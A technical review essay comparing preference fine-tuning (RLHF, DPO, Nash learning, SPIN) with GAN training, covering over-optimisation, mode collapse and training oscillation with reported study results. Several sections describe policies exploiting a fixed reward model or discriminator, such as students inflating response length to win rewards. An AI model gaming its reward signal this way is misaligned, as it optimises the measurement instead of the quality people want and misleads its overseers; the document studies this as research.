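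The experiments used hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored each solution relative to that of a conventional solver. DMPO reached 43.9 per cent on the text version of the problems and 43.1 per cent on the version with images, compared with 40.1 and 38.4 per cent for GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5 per cent and GRPO's was 42.5 per cent. These gains in the quality of solutions may come from better exploration during training, but the scores do not measure how many different solutions the model finds. DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's. Li, Li and colleagues read this as confident execution of varied strategies, but one would also expect lower entropy from a narrower policy.

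Forward KL has done less well in studies that change only the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions of KL between policy and reference model while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. Reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for such problems. Results also depended on the formula used to estimate the divergence from samples, especially for forward KL. The label may also not match the divergence used, since GX-Chen and colleagues note that some implementations intended to use reverse KL, including GRPO, may have estimated forward KL instead.

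*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports a similar result for a different penalty, which limits how far each update moves the policy from the version that generated the latest samples. Forward KL made the learning curves steadier but lowered final performance, which the paper attributes to an overly cautious policy.

These results are compatible. A forward-KL penalty holds the policy near a distribution that contains both good and bad responses, which usually lowers the reward. Fitting a target can do better if the bad responses are removed first, as when Li, Zhou and colleagues stored only correct answers. The choice of target then produces much of the benefit that one might expect from a "mass-covering" divergence.

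### Preference losses under equal tuning

DPO has many competitors besides f-DPO, and papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats the old ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, much as Lucic and colleagues did for GANs. Some of the losses they compared skip the separate stage of supervised fine-tuning and have no equivalent of β. When the researchers added both and tuned each method properly, these losses performed about as well as DPO. The exact formula for the implicit reward made little difference. Whether a loss compares two responses or scores each one separately mattered more.

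That result is about response quality, so it does not establish that the losses preserve variety equally well. In f-DPO, the choice of divergence visibly affected both accuracy and entropy at a given β. The practical lesson from GANs still applies. A new loss needs to be compared with alternatives that get the same tuning, which for preference losses includes a search over β.

Goodfellow's argument about divergences applies only partly to preference fine-tuning. A mass-covering divergence still does not guarantee that a model covers its modes. His reason was that GAN training fails to reach an optimum that all the divergences share, whereas in preference fine-tuning the optimum depends on the divergence and can be narrow under either direction of KL. Forward KL then gives low-reward responses a larger share of the probability than reverse KL does, but it leaves a rare good answer just as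 rare relative to a common one.

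## Optimising against a fixed judge

The formula for the optimal policy takes the reward as given, but a reward model only estimates what people prefer. A GAN's discriminator is also an estimate, but it can correct its mistakes because it keeps training on the generator's latest samples. A reward model that finished training before the policy began to change is not updated on the policy's new outputs, so it cannot correct its mistakes this way.

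Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove a result that puts the difference into numbers. They study a judge that learns, with the Bradley-Terry loss, to score a teacher model's responses above a student model's. The best possible score for a response y is

r(y) = log(p_teacher(y) / p_student(y)) + c

where p_student belongs to whichever version of the student supplied the judge's training samples, and c is the same for every response to a prompt. In the digits example, where the generator draws too many 1s, a 7 scores log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, and a 1 scores −0.59 (with c = 0). This gap closes as the generator approaches an even split, but only if the judge keeps training.

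Retraining an RLHF reward model on new comparisons can correct its mistakes about unfamiliar responses, but the comparisons give no reason to lower a good response's score when it becomes common. People compare two responses on merit, so under the Bradley-Terry model the ideal scores do not depend on how often the policy produces each response.

### Gold and proxy rewards

Tracking over-optimisation with real people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised GPT-3 models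 against a proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of about 5.9. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gold scores followed two curves:

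Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Both curves rise from zero to a peak and then fall. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b · d. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL is 7.4 and returns to zero when the KL is about 55. The proxy score rises throughout.

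Nobody derived these curves from theory, and the second cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n curve, which Gao and colleagues chose using data on up to 1,000 samples, still held at 60,000.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, as the reward model grew, b fell smoothly while a hardly changed. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to a KL of 20 and raises it to 1.79. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

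Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which they switched off in their other experiments. It raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, where its effect resembled stopping the run early. This suggests that a penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not help it find better responses at that distance, although they warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

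Gao and colleagues discuss four ways in which a proxy can mislead. The first is noise. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising the proxy never lowers the true score, but the true score rises by only a fraction of the proxy's rise, equal to the true score's share of the total variance. The result is similar in the second case, where the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. They attribute falls in the true score mainly to a third problem, responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep raising its score long after extra length has stopped helping. Fourth, a policy could actively manipulate the proxy, but they considered their models too weak to do this.

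Retraining should help with unfamiliar responses, because the new comparisons cover them. Suppose developers train k reward models in turn, each on fresh comparisons, and the policy moves a distance of d/k against each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, every round contributes (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Retraining therefore adds b · d · log k but does not change the a term, so it does not recover what the policy loses to noise. In the example, four rounds would turn a gain of zero at a KL of 55 into a gain of 5.1. That figure is doubtful because, under the formula, gains increase without limit as k grows. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but they did not test it.

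*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran such rounds, again with a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from one round to the next, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and did not eliminate it. Starting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation.

### DPO over-optimises too

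DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results follow the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tuned Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with low β, which constrains the KL only weakly, often did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data.

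The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact formula.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' explanation is that a finite set of comparisons leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives the first two equal probability, and the dataset holds two comparisons between them, with each winning one. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy makes those two equally likely. This is true of a policy that gives them 50 per cent each, but also of one that gives them 1 per cent each and puts 98 per cent on the third response, which nobody has rated. In a small simulation, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to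 sequences outside the dataset, some of it taken from the preferred response.

DPO's judge is its implicit reward, which changes with every update, but the set of comparisons stays fixed. So a judge that keeps learning can still give the policy misleading rewards if nobody rates the policy's new responses.

Over-optimisation is hard to detect from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had almost no relation to the quality of the summaries. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. IPO's loss is (x − 1)², where x is the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response. This loss rises once the gap exceeds 1, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

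### The 2022 exchange on GANs

In 2022 Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman published *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay on the limits of AI systems' long-term planning. In the comments, Barak urged care when training one model to produce outputs while training another to supervise them, because the pair can settle into an equilibrium in which both have drifted away from what people would call good. His example was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned by RLHF, where optimising the reward model first raised human ratings and eventually lowered them. The commenter Gwern doubted that GANs' problems were as fundamental as this implied, and asked for evidence that they persist in very large GANs such as BigGAN.

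A co-author of the scaling-law paper replied that its reward model trains only on samples from the original policy, while a GAN's discriminator constantly trains on new ones. Iterated retraining is closer to a GAN, and the co-author expected less over-optimisation in that case. The co-author concluded that GAN mode collapse "is largely unrelated" to the effect in the paper.

The reply is right about the mechanism. Barak's warning describes two learners, but standard RLHF keeps the reward model fixed and trains only the policy. Barak also argued that maximising an approximation of a measure pushes towards the inputs where the approximation is worst, which can happen with only one learner. This second argument describes Gao and colleagues' results well, but not mode collapse in GANs, which occurs even though the discriminator keeps learning.

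But the reply does not settle whether over-optimisation can itself reduce variety. A reward model's errors may all favour one style, in which case a policy that exploits them will produce that style whatever the prompt.

### Reward-model bias in image generation

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this in image models. The experiments used FLUX, an open text-to-image model, and HPS-v2.1, a reward model that scores how well an image's embedding matches its prompt's embedding. HPS-v2.1 favours smooth, glossy pictures. It gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered image that was supposed to be minimalist, and adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score.

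To measure the damage they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that ask for specific and varied attributes. There are 800 prompts for each of four dimensions:

- Faces of different ages, ethnicities and features. The measure is the average similarity between the generated faces, so lower is better.
- Painting styles, of which there are 27. The measure is how much of a large art collection the generated images match, relative to real paintings.
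- Layouts of two to five objects. The measure is how little the objects' positions overlap between images for the same prompt.
- Tone. The measure is the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast.

All of these measures except layout compare images for different prompts. A low score therefore means the model ignores what users ask for, which is worse than giving everyone a similar answer to the same vague request.

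The first four tuned models in the table used HPS-v2.1 as their reward, each with a different training method. D²-Align is Chen and colleagues' method.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 score | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
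| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with corrected reward | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

The two models with the highest reward had the least variety on every dimension. This matched the judgement of 20 human evaluators, who picked FLUX 26.7 per cent of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7 per cent when choosing which of the first five models best delivered the requested variety of tone.

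D²-Align keeps the reward model's weights fixed and shifts the prompt's embedding by a learned vector before computing the score. The first stage freezes the image model and learns the vector that gives the highest scores to that model's own images. The second stage fixes the vector and tunes the image model on the shifted score. The procedure needs no new human labels. It also seems to work partly by anchoring the image model to its original outputs, since the first stage raises the scores of images the untuned model already produces.

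The comparison between methods is not quite fair, because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps and D²-Align tuned its image model for only 20. The last row of the table is a better test, because Chen and colleagues kept DanceGRPO's own settings and changed only the reward. Variety recovered on all four dimensions and clearly exceeded the starting model's on three of them. But the corrected run otherwise improved little on the starting model. Its HPS-v2.1 score rose only from 0.310 to 0.319, and its score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for, fell from 0.663 to 0.641. Variety may have recovered partly because the corrected reward pushes the model less hard.

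Still, changing the judge while keeping the same training algorithm changed how much variety survived. In preference fine-tuning, a flawed reward model can therefore cause both over-optimisation and a loss of variety. GANs lose variety for a different reason. Fine-tuning can also lose variety with a perfect reward model, because a small β narrows the optimum.

### A judge that learns alongside the model

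In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) directly compared a fixed judge with one that keeps learning. They trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone, using a method they call generative adversarial distillation. The student is the generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score, and it learns to score GPT-5-Chat's response above the student's. The student receives that score as its reward, and both networks keep learning.

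To test a fixed discriminator, they fine-tuned a student on GPT-5-Chat's responses for one epoch, then froze it and trained a discriminator on its outputs for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and optimised the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's responses to the test requests averaged 329. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

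The moving judge did not entirely prevent responses from growing longer. The largest student's responses averaged 439 tokens after training, up from 322, and Ye and colleagues chose among saved versions of each model partly by whether the response length was acceptable.

Retraining the judge also did not make the student cover every mode. In a toy experiment, the teacher was a mixture of bell curves over the numbers 0 to 9 and the student was a single bell curve. Supervised training spread the student over all the outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on the modes it could reach. The formula from Ma and colleagues predicts this. With an ideal, up-to-date judge, the student's average reward is −KL(student ‖ teacher) plus a constant, so training minimises reverse KL. The toy student was too simple to fit every mode, so the experiment cannot show what a more flexible one would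 do. Even so, it supports the 2022 reply. Retraining the judge ended exploitation in the language models, but an adversarial student can still leave modes out.

The advice on the judge's size also changes when the judge keeps training alongside the model. Gao and colleagues found that larger fixed reward models were safer to optimise against. In adversarial distillation, however, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 on a test when trained with a discriminator its own size and 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Ye and colleagues conclude that the student and discriminator need to be evenly matched.

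A judge that trains only on the latest samples can forget how to penalise earlier faults. Ma and colleagues describe a student that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The judge then sees only refusals and may lose its ability to penalise invented facts, although the student could return to them. They addressed this by keeping old samples, a method GAN researchers had already used for images. They filled half of each of the judge's training batches from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, but still rewarded the student only on fresh responses. Across two students and three evaluating models, average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than with ordinary adversarial distillation. In the one run they examined closely, the judge's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times.

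### The price in human labels

Refreshing the judge carries over from GANs to preference fine-tuning, but each refresh requires paying people to compare the policy's latest responses, because only people can supply human preferences. A GAN's labels are free, because whether an image is real depends only on where it came from. Labels are also free in adversarial distillation, where the teacher's response counts as better by definition.

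Reusing old labels is a poor substitute for collecting new ones. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, while four times as many comparisons did substantially better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance. A refresh that adds to an existing dataset might need fewer new comparisons, and the results on forgetting suggest that developers should keep the old ones in any case.

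Developers could instead buy all their labels at the start, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model in which rewards follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL the policy is allowed, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. If p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 100,000 to 400,000 raises the limit that the labels impose by less than 6 per cent and justifies only about 1.4 more KL. Exceeding that increase in KL risks over-optimisation.

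Their experiments also show slow growth. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train small reward models. The best gold score reachable by best-of-n sampling closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. Log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, but growth in proportion to M fitted much worse, at 0.571.

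The limit assumes that developers choose the pairs without any information about the rewards. It therefore doesn't cover comparisons of responses that the policy has learned to produce because a reward model overrates them. Those comparisons target the reward model's worst errors, so they may well be more useful than the same number collected in advance. None of these studies measured how many advance comparisons each one could replace when real people do the labelling. Using a stronger model as the labeller would save money, but its errors would then be the fixed ones, and the policy could learn to exploit them.

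Constraining the judge requires no extra labels. GAN researchers limit how steeply the discriminator's score can change, for instance with the gradient penalty. The nearest equivalents in preference fine-tuning are IPO's target for the reward gap and ensembles, which combine several reward models so that one model's error counts for less. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles reduce overoptimisation. Ensembles do little to prevent errors that all the members share, such as a preference for length learned from the same comparisons. D²-Align can correct such a shared bias, but so far the evidence for it comes from image models.

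## Training both players at once: oscillation and its remedies

Continuing to train the judge can correct its errors, but each correction also changes the objective of the model being trained. The two networks may therefore never converge, even if each follows its own gradient correctly.

### The game V(x, y) = xy

Goodfellow demonstrates the problem with a game in which each player controls a single number. One player chooses x and wants V = xy to be low, and the other chooses y and wants it to be high. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving alone. If both follow their gradients in infinitely small steps,

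dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x

The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x · (−y) + 2y · x = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at their starting distance.

Real training takes steps of some finite size h. If both players move at once, they go to x − hy and y + hx, and

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

At h = 0.1, every step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by about 64 per cent (a factor of 1.01⁵⁰). Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but cannot reverse it.

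The extragradient method computes the same step but uses it only to look ahead. It then returns to the starting position and moves with the gradients found at the look-ahead point:

x_new = x − h(y + hx) = (1 − h²)x − hy

y_new = y + h(x − hy) = (1 − h²)y + hx

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴, which is 0.9901 at h = 0.1. After 100 steps the players are about 39 per cent closer to the equilibrium. Optimistic gradient descent shrinks the distance almost as much with half the work, because it computes only one gradient per step. It moves by twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

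Another remedy changes the game instead of the steps. It adds a penalty to each player's loss for being far from zero, (β/2)x² for one and (β/2)y² for the other. Plain simultaneous steps then multiply the squared distance by (1 − βh)² + h², which is again 0.9901 when β and h are both 0.1. At this step size, a penalty with β below 0.05 is too weak, and the players still spiral outward.

### Which GANs converge

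*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) presents a GAN that behaves like this game. All the real data sit at zero, the generator outputs a single point, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero with an adjustable slope. The slope pushes the generator towards the data and steepens until it arrives, so the generator overshoots and the process repeats from the other side. Simultaneous steps move the pair away from equilibrium for every step size and starting point. Alternating steps, which real GANs use, kept the pair in a stable orbit.

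Mescheder and colleagues then worked out which methods converge if training starts close enough to the equilibrium. This depends on whether the data fill the space around them or lie on a thin surface within it. Photographs are closer to the second case, because almost all combinations of pixels look like noise.

| Method | Data fill the space | Data on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | converges | may not |
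| Wasserstein GAN | may not | may not |
| Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty | may not | may not |
| Noise added to the samples | converges | converges |
| Gradient penalty centred on zero | converges | converges |

The Wasserstein gradient penalty keeps the length of the discriminator's gradient near 1, while the zero-centred penalty moves it toward 0. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be flat so that it stops changing the generator. The zero-centred penalty encourages this flatness, but the Wasserstein penalty prevents it. In the one-point GAN, the zero-centred penalty is (γ/2) times the square of the discriminator's slope, much like the penalty on y above.

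These results concern behaviour near the equilibrium, so they are only a rough guide to practice. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that the penalised Wasserstein GAN has worked well for others. Still, in their own training on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the unpenalised GAN quickly lost modes, while the zero-centred penalty kept training stable.

Rotation may not be the only cause of divergence. In *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved that an idealised version of GAN training, which moves the whole distribution rather than a network's weights, reaches the data distribution. They attribute divergence to the step that fits the network, which pulls each generated sample towards its own target point even though only the samples' overall distribution needs to match.

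### Late collapse in BigGAN

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), which introduced BigGAN, contains some of the evidence that Gwern asked for in 2022. An eightfold increase in batch size raised the Inception Score, a measure of how recognisable the images are, by 46 per cent. But training, which had been stable for a million steps at the smaller batch size, collapsed after 732,000. Widening the network improved the score again, but training collapsed sooner, at about 295,000 steps, and the final design collapsed at around 165,000. The published scores come from copies of the model saved shortly before the collapse.

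Brock and colleagues looked for the cause of collapse in each network separately. Some of the generator's weight matrices grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse, but limiting their growth did not prevent it. A zero-centred gradient penalty on the discriminator prevented the collapse, but it lowered the Inception Score by 45 per cent at the recommended strength and by 20 per cent at the weakest strength that still worked. They concluded that the instability comes from the interaction of the two networks, and that stopping training early gave better results than preventing the collapse.

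RLHF developers also stop training early, but they do so because of over-optimisation, which is gradual and easy to miss, unlike BigGAN's sudden collapse, which is obvious in the images.

### R3GAN: paired samples and two penalties

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, revisited the trade-off between stability and variety. Their model, R3GAN, uses a loss from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) that scores a generated sample relative to a real one. The discriminator minimises

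−log σ(D(real) − D(generated))

and the generator tries to reverse the difference. R3GAN adds zero-centred gradient penalties on both real and generated samples. Huang and colleagues proved that the paired loss alone does not always converge, and that either penalty makes it converge near the equilibrium.

They tested the combinations on stacked digits, as Metz and colleagues had done for unrolling, again with 1,000 modes to find.

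| Loss | Samples penalised | Combinations produced | Reverse KL to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | real and generated | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Original | real and generated | 693 | 0.93 |
| Paired | real only | training diverged | – |
| Original | real only | training diverged | – |

The second row shows that unstable training and missing combinations, often treated as one problem, can occur separately. With both penalties, the original loss trained stably, but the generator still missed 307 combinations. Huang and colleagues explain that the original loss only requires the discriminator to separate real from generated samples overall, so a generator can satisfy it by moving all its samples just past a single boundary. Pairing real and generated samples keeps a boundary near every real sample.

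The last two rows show that a local guarantee can be of little use. In theory, a penalty on real samples is enough for convergence near the equilibrium, but early in training the networks are far from it. A discriminator that has memorised the real images can be flat around them and extremely steep around generated ones. BigGAN's discriminator had memorised its training images. It classified over 98 per cent of them correctly, but only 50 to 55 per cent of new ones.

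On photographs of faces, R3GAN achieved a Fréchet Inception Distance of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a well-known earlier GAN. This metric measures the difference between generated and real images, so lower is better. R3GAN also dropped most of StyleGAN2's special techniques. However, Huang and colleagues trained on ImageNet only at up to 64 by 64 pixels, and BigGAN's collapses occurred at 128 by 128 and above. It remains open whether their loss would prevent those collapses.

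### Why standard RLHF and offline DPO do not cycle

In standard RLHF, the reward model and the reference model are both frozen, so training the policy is gradient ascent on one fixed function, J. If the policy follows the exact gradient in small steps, J rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. The policy therefore cannot cycle, because a cycle would return J to an earlier value. The same argument applies to offline DPO, which minimizes one loss on a fixed dataset. The game xy has no such function, because one player pushes V down while the other pushes it up.

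Preference fine-tuning can still be unstable for other reasons. PPO estimates its gradient from a limited number of sampled responses, so individual updates are noisy and can be too large. The policy can also shift toward responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. DPO can reduce its loss while the preferred responses become less likely.

PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward, is another weak point. Wang and colleagues blamed it for the instability they saw with forward-KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties in PPO's reward. These penalties vary over a much wider range than reverse KL, so they are harder for the critic to predict.

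The range can be wide. Let u be the factor by which tuning has changed a response's probability. For the average over the policy's own samples to equal the reverse KL, each response needs a penalty of log u. For the average to equal the forward KL, the penalty has to be (1/u) · log(1/u). If a response has become 100 times rarer, the reverse KL penalty is −4.6, the forward KL penalty is 461, and the Jensen-Shannon penalty, in the form Wang and colleagues use, is 64, all before multiplying by β. Such responses seldom appear in a batch, but when one does, its penalty is far larger than anything else the critic has to predict.

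Wang and colleagues' remedy was to take the penalty out of the reward and minimise it as a separate term. For the affected divergences, this gave higher reward at the same distance from the reference model. The critic and the policy learn at the same time, but the critic's loss only measures prediction error, so the two are not opponents as a discriminator and generator are.

### Circular preferences

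Preference fine-tuning becomes a game again when developers stop summarising preferences with a single score per response. Bradley-Terry scores put all responses on one scale, so they cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A group can have such circular preferences even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

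A reward model fitted evenly to these comparisons gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF does not change the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model answers A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, the tuned model does the same. Yet a policy that always answered C would win 62 per cent of comparisons against it.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training a preference model instead. It takes two responses and returns P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a person prefers y to y′. The goal is the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

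π⋆ = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and no other policy can beat it more than half the time. In the example, it gives each answer a third of the time. Against that mixture, A wins half of its comparisons with A, two thirds with B and a third with C, for an average of one half. B and C also average one half.

The two approaches differ more when the groups are slightly unequal. Let 36 per cent of people rank the answers A, B, C and 32 per cent hold each of the other rankings. The Bradley-Terry scores become about 0.053, 0 and −0.053. If the reference model gives the answers equal probability, the optimal policies are:

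| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, β = 0.1 | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| Reward model, β = 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| Nash equilibrium, no KL penalty | 36% | 28% | 36% |

Munos and colleagues make the same point with a similar population and no KL penalty. The policy that maximizes the reward model's score then gives only one answer, and a tiny change in the sizes of the groups can switch it to a different one. The Nash equilibrium stays close to an even split and shifts smoothly as the group sizes change.

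Nash learning preserves several answers when each of them loses to another, but it does not protect variety in general. If 51 per cent of people prefer A to each alternative, the unpenalised equilibrium is to answer A every time. Optimising against a reward model without a penalty gives the same result.

### Finding the equilibrium

Training a policy against itself on circular preferences brings back the rotation. If the policy mostly answers A, the best reply is C, then the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. The usual remedy is the penalty from the xy game, now in the form of a KL term for each player:

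P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)

Munos and colleagues showed that this game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the KL terms make the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same penalised game to tune image-generating diffusion models.

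If the opponent stands still, each player faces an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward for y is its chance of beating the opponent. The formula for the optimal policy therefore applies, and at the equilibrium

π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π⋆)/β)

The policy now appears on both sides, so the reward changes as the policy does. With a 60 to 40 preference between two equally likely answers, the win probabilities always differ by 0.1, and at β = 0.1 the better answer gets 73 per cent of the probability. RLHF gives it 98 per cent at that β, mostly because Bradley-Terry scores span a wider range than win probabilities. Nash learning would also reach 98 per cent at a β of about 0.025.

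Even if the players keep circling, their average position can be the equilibrium. Over one full orbit of the xy game, x and y both average zero. Some algorithms rely on this. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) notes that the guarantee for SPO, a self-play method, applies to an even mixture of the policies from all rounds of training. Using that mixture would require storing the large language model from every round and picking one at random for each response.

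Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, avoids this because its last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. The policy trains against a blend of itself and the reference model, which keeps the opponent closer to the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a version whose opponent can be set anywhere from the policy itself to the model that generated the original data. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies the look-ahead step to the same game.

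The proof for Nash-MD assumes a policy that stores a separate probability for every response. A language model computes all of these probabilities from the same weights, so an update that improves one also changes others. The original guarantee for GANs doesn't account for shared weights either.

### The same loss with different pairs

R3GAN's discriminator loss is almost identical to the loss for a reward model:

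| Network | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| R3GAN discriminator | −log σ(D(real) − D(generated)) |
| Reward model | −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) |

*A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) interprets the paired GAN score as the probability that a given real sample is more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the real sample as the winner.

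R3GAN pairs real examples with generated ones, whereas in preference fine-tuning both responses may come from a model. Suppose a GAN's generator draws only 1s, and half of the real digits are 7s. Half of R3GAN's pairs then rank a real 7 above a generated 1, so the discriminator learns to favour 7s. But if a model writes both responses in every preference pair and never writes a certain kind of answer, no pair contains one, and the loss does not train the policy to produce it. Pairing therefore helps a GAN cover its data, but the same formula gives no such help to a reward model trained on a model's own outputs.

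Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an exception. It applies the DPO loss to pairs in which the preferred response is a human demonstration and the rejected one comes from the model's previous version. That version also serves as the reference model, and the newly trained model replaces it after each round. The human demonstrations serve as the real data, as the teacher's answers do in generative adversarial distillation. Training reaches equilibrium when the model matches the demonstrations, because the preferred and rejected responses can then no longer be told apart.

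Whether the rounds lead there depends on β. Ma and colleagues' formula gives the ideal score for such pairs as log(p_data/π_old), plus a constant. Setting DPO's implicit reward equal to this score gives

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · (p_data(y)/π_old(y))^(1/β)

Take demonstrations that are half 1s and half 7s, and a model that starts with 90 per cent 1s. If every round reaches its optimum, the share of 1s develops as follows:

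| β | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 63% | 57% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 90% | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

At β = 0.5 the model cycles forever, and at 0.1, a common value in DPO, it swings between extremes. This problem is hard to see in practice because each real round stops long before its optimum. Stopping early is therefore part of what keeps SPIN stable, and training each round longer could make the result worse.

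### Adversarially trained reward models

Juneja and colleagues use a full two-player game to train a process reward model, which evaluates each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. A generator rewrites correct steps from mathematical solutions. It receives a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model receives 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. An automatic check determines whether a step is correct by comparing names, numbers and the order of operations with a reference solution.

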